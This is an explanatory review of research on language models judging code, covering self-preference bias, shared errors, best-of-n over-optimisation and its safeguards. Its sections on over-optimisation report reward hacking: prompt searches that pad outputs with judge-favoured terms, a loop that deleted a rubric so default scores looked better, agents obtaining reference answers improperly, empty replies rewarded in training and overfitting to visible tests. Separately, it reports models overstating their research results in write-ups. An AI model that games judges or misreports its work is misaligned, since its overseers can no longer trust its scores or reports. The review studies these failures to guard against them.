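GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall but missed 38% of the failures in its own code. Those failures hardly affect its overall accuracy because they account for only 337 of nearly 70,000 verdicts. Gemma 3 27B missed about half of all failures regardless of who wrote the program, so it reviews its own code badly without favouring it. Qwen 3 235B missed few failures, but its low overall accuracy implies that it also marked nearly half of the passed tests as failures.

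The models didn't revise their programs in this experiment, but when a model marks a failed test as passed, that verdict gives no reason to change the program.

### Why a raw preference proves little

Suppose that a model picks its own program over a rival's 70% of the time. Its program may simply be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express this with a formula. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the rival's, and b the judge's bias towards its own. Then

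P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A high probability can come from either δ or b. To isolate the bias, Chen and colleagues subtract the rate at which a panel of three other models picks the same answers, which estimates σ(δ).

Judged against a reference panel, Qwen2.5-72B slightly undervalued its own answers in one test on general questions. It picked them over Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, while the panel picked them in 54.5%. Without the panel's figure, Qwen's 52.3% would look like a slight self-preference. The panel is an imperfect reference, since it agreed with people on only 74 of 100 questions in a separate check.

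With code, test results can replace the panel. A researcher can keep only the pairs in which the judge's own program fails the tests and the rival's passes, so every vote for the judge's own program is a mistake. However, these mistakes may not be due to bias. The judge failed to solve the problem itself, so it may be unable to tell which program is right, and if it guesses, it will pick its own program half the time.

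### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with someone else's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for guessing. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a right one, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeat the comparison. The measure of self-preference is

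Δ = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

A judge that guesses gives about 50% both times, so Δ is close to zero. The table shows results for six of the eleven judges tested on MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong program | Votes for another model's wrong program | Δ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 |
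| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.8% | 18.9% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 28.6% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | 8.4 |

On average, the eleven judges voted for their own wrong program 33% of the time, only about 4 percentage points more often than they voted for other wrong programs. Across 37,448 comparisons, which also covered mathematics, general knowledge and summaries, about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting this kind of baseline, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. More of the effect generally remained in the larger models. All of these models are now old.

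Two wrong programs can still differ in quality. If the judge's own program mishandles one rare input and the other model's program never returns anything, a fair judge would favour its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only answers with the same error as the judge's. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and code, three of the eleven judges still favoured their own answers by 8 to 13 points, and the other eight did not. The error can't explain the three judges' preference, because both answers contained it. This check works best when a question has a single final answer, since programs can be wrong in many ways.

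When judges reasoned before voting, only one of five had a significant excess on code (Llama 3.3 70B, at 4 points), but Qwen2.5-14B's excess on mathematics rose from −3 to 18 points.

### A taste for documentation

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) used a different control, in which several judges assessed the same pairs. Each judge saw two solutions to a short Python exercise without being told who wrote them. Judges were instructed to assess correctness first and disregard comments and formatting. The table shows how often each judge chose Claude Haiku 4.5's solution over DeepSeek-V3's in one set of pairs.

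| Judge | Original code | Normalised code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

Claude chose its own solutions 11 percentage points more often than DeepSeek did and 12 points more often than Gemini did. If Claude's solutions were better, all three judges should have preferred them about equally. The gap was about the same on pairs where both programs passed the tests or both failed.

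Claude's solutions usually had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when judging Gemini against DeepSeek, where none of the code was its own. Claude showed no preference for its own solutions over Gemini's, which also had docstrings.

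The normalised versions have no comments, docstrings or type annotations, and use standard local names and formatting. They pass the same tests as the originals. When these versions were judged, Claude's excess over Gemini disappeared and its excess over DeepSeek fell to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Normalising made many pairs identical, leaving 184 to judge, so the experiment could have missed a remaining preference of a few points.

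The models were also poor at recognising their own code. Five models judged whether they had written a given solution, and scored 49% to 58% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never identified a solution as its own. When choosing between two solutions, the models mostly picked the longer one as theirs. GPT-5.3-Codex identified Claude Opus 4.6's code only 8% of the time in one set of pairs, possibly because it associated docstrings with Claude models and Opus rarely wrote any.

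But the code carries traces of the model that wrote it. A simple classifier trained to pick out GPT-5's code did so 93% to 96% of the time, even after normalisation.

### A ratio of 20

Pombal and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion from their tests on LiveCodeBench. Let F(J, G) be the share of failed tests by model G's programs that judge J marks as passed. Their measure of self-preference is

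ratio(J) = F(J, J) / average F(J, G) over models G from other families.

GPT-5 marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs from other model families, a ratio of 20. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient towards its own programs and those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B.

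The ratio can make a very good judge look worse than a poor one. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of only 1.3, but it marked its own failed tests as passed 20 points more often than other families'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher ratio but a smaller difference, 13 points.

GPT-5's mistakes are also harder to detect than most. About 65% of its failed tests came from programs that the twelve judges often misjudged, compared with 19% for the much weaker Gemma 3 4B. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. These estimates are rough because each is based on fewer than 250 tests, but all are well above 1.

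A committee of five judges from different companies, including GPT-5, decided by majority vote, so it could pass a failed test only if at least two models other than GPT-5 agreed. It still passed GPT-5's failed tests at 4.2 times the rate for other families' failures. GPT-5's self-preference alone can't explain that, so part of the original ratio of 20 must reflect how hard its mistakes are for any judge to spot.

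Familiarity is another possible cause. A language model usually assigns higher probabilities to tokens in its own text than to tokens in other text, and a judge may favour more predictable text. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs in the most predictable quarter for each judge, the average ratio was still 1.48. But this test needs token probabilities, so it covered nine open models and excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models. The quarter is also wide enough that the judge's own programs may still be the most predictable ones in it.

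For the same nine judges, the ratio was 1.9 on programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.7 on those it didn't. Recognising its own work may make a judge lenient. But Barkhordar and Thapa found that models tend to identify long, well-documented code as their own, so the same features could make a judge both identify a program as its own and overlook its faults.

### Do the findings conflict?

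GPT-5 had apparently opposite results in the two studies. In one, it showed no preference for its own short functions over DeepSeek-V3's, but in the other it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed contest tests as those of other model families.

Both results can be right because the studies measure different things. In *Style, Not Self*, both programs passed or both failed in 228 of the 254 pairs from Claude and DeepSeek. A judge could choose a wrong program over a right one in only the other 26. The study therefore mostly measures preferences between equally correct programs, while the LiveCodeBench ratio counts only failures.

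Program length may also contribute. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. The functions in *Style, Not Self* averaged only 7 to 20 lines.

Neither study shows whether authorship itself affects verdicts on harder code. Pombal and colleagues didn't normalise style, so documentation or layout could account for some of the ratio. The author and the judge can also make the same mistake. Suppose that GPT-5 always passes a failure if it repeats, as judge, the mistake that caused it, and passes 1.9% of its other failures. If r is the share of its failures with a repeated mistake, then

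0.38 = r + (1 − r) × 0.019,

which gives r ≈ 0.37. Repeated mistakes behind little more than a third of GPT-5's failures could therefore produce the whole ratio of 20 without any preference for its own work. A better test would normalise the contest programs, then compare the judge's own failures with other models' programs that return the same wrong outputs.

### Overstated reports

A model can choose fairly between two programs and still describe its own results too favourably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent human-written paper that the models had not seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

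An article subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, in experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models overstated these results in their write-ups.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a related, recurring fault in AI agents: poor judgement about what is good enough to publish. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help and wrote up their work, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

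These studies cover very few projects, and neither measures how often a coding agent wrongly reports that it has finished an ordinary programming task. That rate matters for any loop that stops when the agent reports success. If an agent solves 30% of its tasks, and reports success on all of those and on 40% of its failures, only about 52% of its reports will be true.

If the loop also passes the agent's summary to a separate judge, an overstated summary could sway the verdict, as other favourable notes did.

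### A fresh context

Starting a new conversation for the judge removes the author's plan, explanations and claims of success, so the judge can't accept a line of code because of an argument made earlier. A new conversation should also help the judge catch slips, such as a requirement the author dropped during a long session, because the judge starts again from the goal.

However, the judges in the code experiments already saw the programs without the author's reasoning. Claude Haiku still had its 11-point excess, and GPT-5 still missed 38% of its own failed tests.

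A fresh context can't remove a blind spot that comes from the model's weights, because the author and the judge share those weights. For example, if the goal is "return the median of a list without changing the list", a model might interpret the last four words as a ban on adding or removing items, and write a function that sorts the list in place with `values.sort()`. In a new conversation, the same model is likely to interpret the goal the same way and pass the function. Hiding the author's reasoning doesn't prevent this, because the judge can misread the goal in the same way without it.

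Similarly, a model that treats a flawed algorithm as correct when it writes a program may make the same mistake as a judge and predict that the tests will pass.

### A different model

A model with different weights from the one that wrote the code is less likely to make the same mistake. The judge should also come from another family, because judges can be lenient towards models from their own. GPT-5 marked GPT-oss-120B's failed tests as passed at 12 times the rate for unrelated models, and GPT-oss-120B did so for GPT-5's at 9 times that rate. The ratios for the two Claude models were 1.6 and 1.7.

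The replacement judge also has to be accurate. Gemma 3 27B showed no self-preference on LiveCodeBench, but it marked as passed half of the tests that other model families' programs had failed. It would probably miss more faults in GPT-5's programs than GPT-5 would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems more promising because it made this mistake on only 17% of other families' failed tests, although its rate on GPT-5's failures may be higher because they are harder to detect.

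Models from different companies also share some errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model's program had failed, where the right verdict is always "failed". The largest judges from five companies agreed more than chance would predict, so they tended to miss the same failures, which limits how much a committee of judges can help. A majority vote of five judges cut GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3, but required five calls per verdict.

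If the bias comes from a preference for a certain style, normalising both programs may be enough to fix it without changing the judge. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers to general questions in the same style, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's measured bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A model that rewrites code might fix or add a bug, so a rule-based normaliser like Barkhordar and Thapa's is safer.

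### Running the code

Running a program shows whether it passes a test, so a judge doesn't have to predict the result. GPT-5 marked 128 of its own failed tests as passed, and running the programs on those tests would have exposed all of these errors.

The result is independent of the author only if the test is. A model that misreads the goal can repeat the misreading in its own tests. For the original median function, it might write only the first of these two checks:

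```python
data = [3, 1, 2]
median(data)
assert sorted(data) == [1, 2, 3]   # passes: no item was added or lost
assert data == [3, 1, 2]           # fails: the order has changed
```

A test from the user or the project's existing suite is more likely to include the second check. If neither exists, the loop can have the model explain how it interprets "without changing the list" before it writes any code. The user can then correct a misreading that both the model and a judge with the same weights would miss.

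## What happens when a search keeps pushing the score up?

A program can have the highest score in a pool because it is the best one or because the judge overrated it. As a search scores more programs, the judge's errors tend to account for more of the winner's score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

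A judge can overrate the winner without harming the search. Suppose the candidates' quality is normally distributed with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. On average, half of a score's distance from 5 is error, so a program that scores 8 has an expected quality of 6.5.

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
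|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 |

The judge overrates the top-scoring program by 1.1 points in a pool of 10 programs and by 2.3 in a pool of 1,000, but the larger pool still gives a better program. Quality falls only if bad programs become more common as scores approach the top of the scale.

### Rare errors and repeated attempts

Suppose that 1% of a generator's programs are wrong but receive the top score of 10, and that no correct program scores above 9. The chance that a pool of n programs contains at least one of these overrated programs is

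1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 10% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and 95% for n = 300. Best-of-n returns an overrated program whenever the pool contains one. A search with 300 candidates therefore fails at least 95% of the time, even if the judge scores the other 99% of programs perfectly. Someone who tested the judge on 100 programs beforehand would have a 37% chance of seeing no such error.

If correct programs can also score 10, the chance that the search picks a wrong one depends on what share of the programs with that score are wrong. Suppose 4% of all candidates are correct and score 10, 1% are wrong and score 10, and the search breaks ties at random. A winner with a score of 10 is then wrong one time in five, however large the pool is.

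A search can also get a wrong program accepted by submitting it repeatedly. If each call to the judge has an independent 10% chance of error, the program has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 submissions, the same as if the search had submitted 20 different wrong programs. Deciding each submission by a majority of five calls lowers this to 16% but takes five times as many calls. Reusing the first verdict keeps the chance at 10%, unless the search gets a new verdict by making a trivial edit, such as renaming a variable. Neither remedy helps with a program that the judge overrates on every call.

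### Intended reward, proxy reward and the gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a formal account of these failures. Let π be the distribution of programs that a search returns, Q their intended quality and S the judge's score. Then

intended reward: J(π) = E[Q(x, g)]

proxy reward: Ĵ(π) = E[S(x, g)]

gap(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

Over-optimisation happens when Ĵ rises while J stalls or falls.

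*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a proxy as hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended one. Any judge that ranks even two programs in the wrong order is hackable in this sense. In practice, these errors matter only if the search can reach the misranked programs.

A constant error widens the gap but doesn't harm a search that only ranks programs, because their order stays the same. An error does harm when it makes some programs that the search can reach score higher than better ones.

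Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs, scored from 0 to 1:

| Output | Share of what the generator writes | Intended quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On the generator's ordinary output, this judge's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with intended quality, which is higher than any judge of code achieved against human ratings in the studies above. Its serious errors affect only 4% of the output. But these are the averages when best-of-n selects by the judge's score:

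| Candidates | Judge's score | Intended quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Quality peaks at eight candidates. With 100 candidates, the search's result is slightly worse than the generator's first attempt, even though the judge's score has more than tripled.

Quality can also fall from the start. In a second version of the example, the judge gives 0.90 to the worthless output a, which the generator writes half the time. Choosing the higher-scoring of just two candidates then lowers average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. Khalaf and colleagues describe two other possibilities with an imperfect judge, in which quality rises throughout or falls at first and then rises.

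### The best-of-n divergence bound

Researchers often measure how hard a search has optimised by how much its results differ from the generator's ordinary output. If the generator writes program x with probability p₀(x) and the search returns it with probability p(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

d = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x)).

For best-of-n, this is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. The bound is 0 for one candidate, 1.4 for 10, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in candidates eventually adds about 2.3.

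Many earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a generator has two equally likely outputs. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however many samples the generator draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same thing twice. For a short task such as the median function, where a model may repeat a few versions, the true divergence could be much lower than the formula gives.

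A small divergence limits how much the gap can grow. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that

|gap(π) − gap(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2),

where π₀ is the generator's ordinary output. But the average error can't change by more than M in any case, so the guarantee is useful only while d is below 2. With the best-of-n bound in place of d, it stops being useful at 20 candidates.

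The divergence also doesn't measure whether the search has moved toward programs that the judge overrates. A search can move far from the generator's ordinary output and find programs that the judge scores correctly, or move slightly and find one that the judge overrates.

### Early measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two rewards separate. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model (a model that outputs a score) in place of people. They trained smaller models to imitate it, then optimised replies from GPT-3 models against the imitations. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, its change followed the curve

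R = √d (α − β√d),

where α and β depend on the imitation. They chose this form from searches with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also fitted a later search with 60,000.

The curve peaks at √d = α/2β and returns to zero at α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if quality peaked at 10 candidates, the gain would be gone by about 740. Imitations that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better results. The experiments used ordinary text, so the values of α and β don't apply to judges of code.

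*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure without any training. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times, using criticism and scores from a second copy of itself. The judge's scores stayed high in the last round, while human ratings fell. Another copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones.

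The author and judge diverged from human raters when both saw the same number of earlier drafts, but not significantly when they saw different numbers. This somewhat supports grading in a separate context, as Outcomes does. With GPT-4, the judge was still too generous, but human ratings rose in later rounds.

### Over-optimisation on code

The clearest test on code is in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). For each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs and judged them without seeing any tests. The table compares how often the model approved the selected program with how often that program passed hidden tests.

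| Candidates | Judge approves | Tests pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 47% | 27% | 20 points |
| 16 | about 88% | 29% | 59 points |

Selection nearly doubled the judge's approval rate but hardly changed the share of working programs. Quality didn't fall here, but someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the search was improving the code.

The gap has a ceiling. If a is the share of selected programs that are right, f the false acceptance rate and m the false rejection rate, then

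gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

The gap can therefore be largest on hard problems and with weak generators. When 29% of the selected programs were correct, the gap could be at most 71 points, and it reached 59.

A better judge reduced the gap but didn't remove it. When Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, the gap with 16 candidates was 38 points. Telling it to write its own solution before assessing the candidate reduced the gap to 23 points. The same instruction raised the smaller judge's gap from 59 to 64 points, probably because most of the solutions it wrote were wrong.

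Having the judge write its own answer first worked much better on school mathematics, where it cut one judge's false acceptance rate from 72% to 1%. In mathematics the judge can compare its final number with the one it is grading, but two correct programs may look completely different.

A flat pass rate can also mean that the judge can't rank the candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 chat prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Using its scores to choose the best of four answers captured 21% of the gain from a perfect choice, mainly because it often gave several answers the same score. When there were only two answers, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the share from 21% to 61%.

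More attempts can also hide a broken generator. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) gave 421 short Python problems to a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on a judge's verdicts. About 67% of its answers were not valid Python, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 61% of the invalid ones. The table shows how often at least one of 128 answers to a problem passed each check.

| Generator | Judge | Judge and syntax check | Tests |
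|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 97% | 97% | 44% |
| After training on the judge's verdicts | 96% | 67% | 28% |

With one attempt per problem, the judge's scores for the two generators differed by 16 points. With 128 attempts, the difference was less than one point, because even a poor generator eventually produces something the judge accepts.

These results don't show that the training taught the model to exploit the judge. The same trained model had produced less than 1% invalid code in an earlier run, and Fetanat could not determine what had changed. The test results also understate how much of the code is correct, because many problems don't state the function name that their tests call. Supplying the names in a separate run raised the original model's pass rate on those problems from 12% to 79%. The judge's approvals of invalid Python are still clear errors.

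Both experiments on code used open judges that were much weaker than the best current models. A stronger judge may leave a smaller gap, as Qwen3-8B did, but stronger generators can also produce mistakes that are harder to detect.

### Wahi's field report

Wahi, whose six rounds of judge calibration were described earlier, also reports on automatic searches for better prompts that were guided by such judges. One model rewrote a prompt, and the system tested the new version and kept it if the measured result improved. Nine of the ten sets of test cases involved legal and commercial documents, and the other involved code quality.

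The code judge overrated programs that looked tidy. One service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, but an expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave it a 4 and called the error handling defensive. A search guided by these scores would be unlikely to fix either fault.

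In a document-review task, the search raised the judge's scores without making the model better at the task. The judge compared the model's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain terms. A revised prompt made the model put those terms into every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

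Another loop tried to improve the code judge itself by reducing the average difference between its ratings and the reference ratings. One revision replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software that read them filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The average difference fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected that revision.

In an invented example, experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4 and 5, so the judge's average error is 1.33. A default rating of 3 for every program has a lower average error, 0.67, but it can't distinguish a good program from a bad one. The loop would have detected the problem if it had treated a missing rating as a failure.

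Mistakes in the reference labels also affected the search. One label wrongly marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant, so the search deleted correct tax rules from the prompt. In some early runs, agents also obtained reference answers improperly, which raised the pass rate on one set from 68.1% to 100%.

These are useful examples of what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. The report has one author, uses one family of models and gives results from single runs. The sets contained 9 to 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. The systems are private, so nobody else can repeat the work.

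### A training run that collapsed

Training can go further than selection because it changes what the generator writes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to reasoning questions by comparing them with reference answers. The model in training came to write very short replies with no real content, and the judge kept rewarding them. At the same time, the trained model's divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

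A judge's false acceptance rate matters most in comparison with how often honest attempts are rewarded. If a model is rewarded on 30% of questions when it tries to solve them and on 50% when it writes something empty, training pushes it towards empty replies, whereas a 1% success rate for empty replies would push it away from them. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the tested empty replies 51% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 less than 1%. Very hard questions remain a risk even with a good judge, because honest attempts at them are rarely rewarded.

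Zhao, Liu and colleagues retrained smaller judges after adding 20,000 contentless replies, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the contentless replies in the test and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. This retraining protects against one kind of failure, but a search may find another. Majority voting and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably prevent the failure. For code, a simple check that the reply contains a program that runs would have blocked it.

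### Tests that can overrule the judge

A simple protection is to reject any program that fails a mechanical check, whatever score the judge gives it. In Fetanat's experiment, a syntax check removed 30 points of false success from the trained model's results. The check takes almost no compute and doesn't run the code. But the remaining 67% was still far above the 28% that passed the tests, so a syntax check can't replace the tests.

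Wahi applied the same rule to prompt changes. Over about 50 iterations, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six involved changes that a model reviewer had approved but that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the deleted rubric. According to another part of the report, only a person caught that deletion, so the count overstates what the automatic checks did.

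These measurements used most of the computing. In one run on 100 cases, proposing and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens, while testing it used about 45 million. This is another reason to start with checks that need little computing.

Tests also become an objective if the search has access to them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower under all three search methods.

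One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join tables or group rows, but failed when one query needed both. In another task, the search had already found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler task grew by 25 points. The hidden tests are harder than the visible ones, so part of the gap would exist even if the agents had not tried to exploit the tests.

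A judge can add protection here by checking the source for code that only appears to do the job. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, in which model judges detected such code better than hidden tests did. A loop could therefore require a program to pass both the tests and the judge, so that a high score on one can't make up for failing the other. This would also reject more correct programs, since each would have to pass both checks.

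### Held-out cases

Hidden tests reveal over-optimisation only if the search never uses their results. If a developer runs ten searches and keeps the program that scores best on the hidden tests, those tests have become part of the objective. Keeping a final set of tests that nobody uses to make choices avoids this, but it leaves fewer tests to guide the search.

Small held-out sets give weak evidence that an improvement is general. In his largest experiment, Wahi used 81 cases for the search and held out 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the search cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases, which Wahi takes as evidence of a general improvement. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more passes, and rerunning an unchanged system could change the number of passes by one. His smaller sets had only four to eight held-out cases.

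Held-out cases also can't reveal an error that the judge makes everywhere. If it overrates programs with passwords in them, it will overrate them in the held-out cases too. The verdicts on those cases need to come from a different source, such as tests or people.

A second judge is a weaker substitute because judges share errors. In Zhou's experiment on code, three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges at once. A fourth judge, not used in the training, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after.

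Wahi also recommends including a case whose expected answer is deliberately wrong. A system that works legitimately should fail it, so a perfect score suggests that something has leaked or broken. This case should not count towards the ordinary pass rate.

### Human spot checks

People can notice failures that nobody wrote a check for, as happened with the deleted rubric. How many programs they need to read depends on how common the failure is. If 5% of accepted programs have a serious fault that a reviewer would recognise, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If only 1% have such a fault, reviewers need to read about 300 programs for the same 95% chance.

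The sample should come from the programs the search selected, because selection can make a rare fault common. In the five-output example, the worthless-looking output e makes up 0.5% of the generator's output but 39% of the winners when the search chooses from 100 candidates. A reviewer who sampled the generator's ordinary output would probably miss it.

Reviewing is slow, and reviewers disagree, as the studies of patches showed. A search that returns one program needs only one careful review, but training produces thousands of programs, so people can read only a small share. They also need to keep reviewing new samples because the generator changes.

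### Limits on iterations

If quality falls as a search continues, stopping early avoids the later part of the decline. In the five-output example, a limit of eight candidates gives an average quality of 0.68, while a limit of 100 gives 0.29. But in the example with normally distributed errors, stopping at 10 candidates instead of 1,000 gives up 1.2 points of real improvement. The judge's score rises in both examples, so it can't show where to stop.

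Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method that uses data on both the judge's scores and true quality to choose the number of candidates. For code, a developer could get this data from problems with trustworthy tests, then use the same number of candidates on problems without tests. This assumes that the judge makes similar errors on both sets of problems.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve true quality for a given divergence from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

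Limits also matter for revision loops, because each rejection gives the generator information about what the judge will accept. Wahi allows three attempts per change, partly for this reason. A program accepted on the third attempt may be an improvement, or it may only fit the judge's criteria more closely. In SpecBench, longer searches also failed to close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and the largest gaps widened in several settings.

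Some damage comes from revision itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) compared revisions of 99 tables with and without the content of the judge's feedback, and found the same net damage either way. Limiting the rounds leaves fewer chances to break a correct result, but a loop should also keep earlier versions so that it can return to one.

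### Machine-checked proofs

For some goals, a proof can replace the judge's verdict. A person writes the goal as a mathematical specification, a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a conventional program called a proof checker verifies every step. For the median function, where s is the input list in sorted order and n is its length, the specification for non-empty lists might be:

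```
If n is odd, the result is s[n // 2].
If n is even, the result is (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2.
After the call, the input list equals the list before the call.
```

The original function can't satisfy the last line. A proof also covers every input its assumptions allow, not just the ones someone chose to test. If the checker is sound, it rejects false proofs no matter how many attempts the search makes.

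The search can still exploit a gap in the specification. Without the specification's last line, the function that reorders the caller's list has a valid proof. Someone therefore has to check the specification against the goal, and the search must not be able to edit the specification. Specifying a whole application can be harder than specifying a short function, and proving a program correct can take far more work than writing it.

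Many goals, such as readable code or a helpful error message, have no precise specification. As the Mathlib study showed, code with checked proofs may still need revision before maintainers accept it.

The proof must also describe the arithmetic the computer performs. In exact arithmetic, the median of two copies of 10³⁰⁸ is 10³⁰⁸, but with Python's floating-point numbers the function returns infinity, because it first adds the two values and their sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold.
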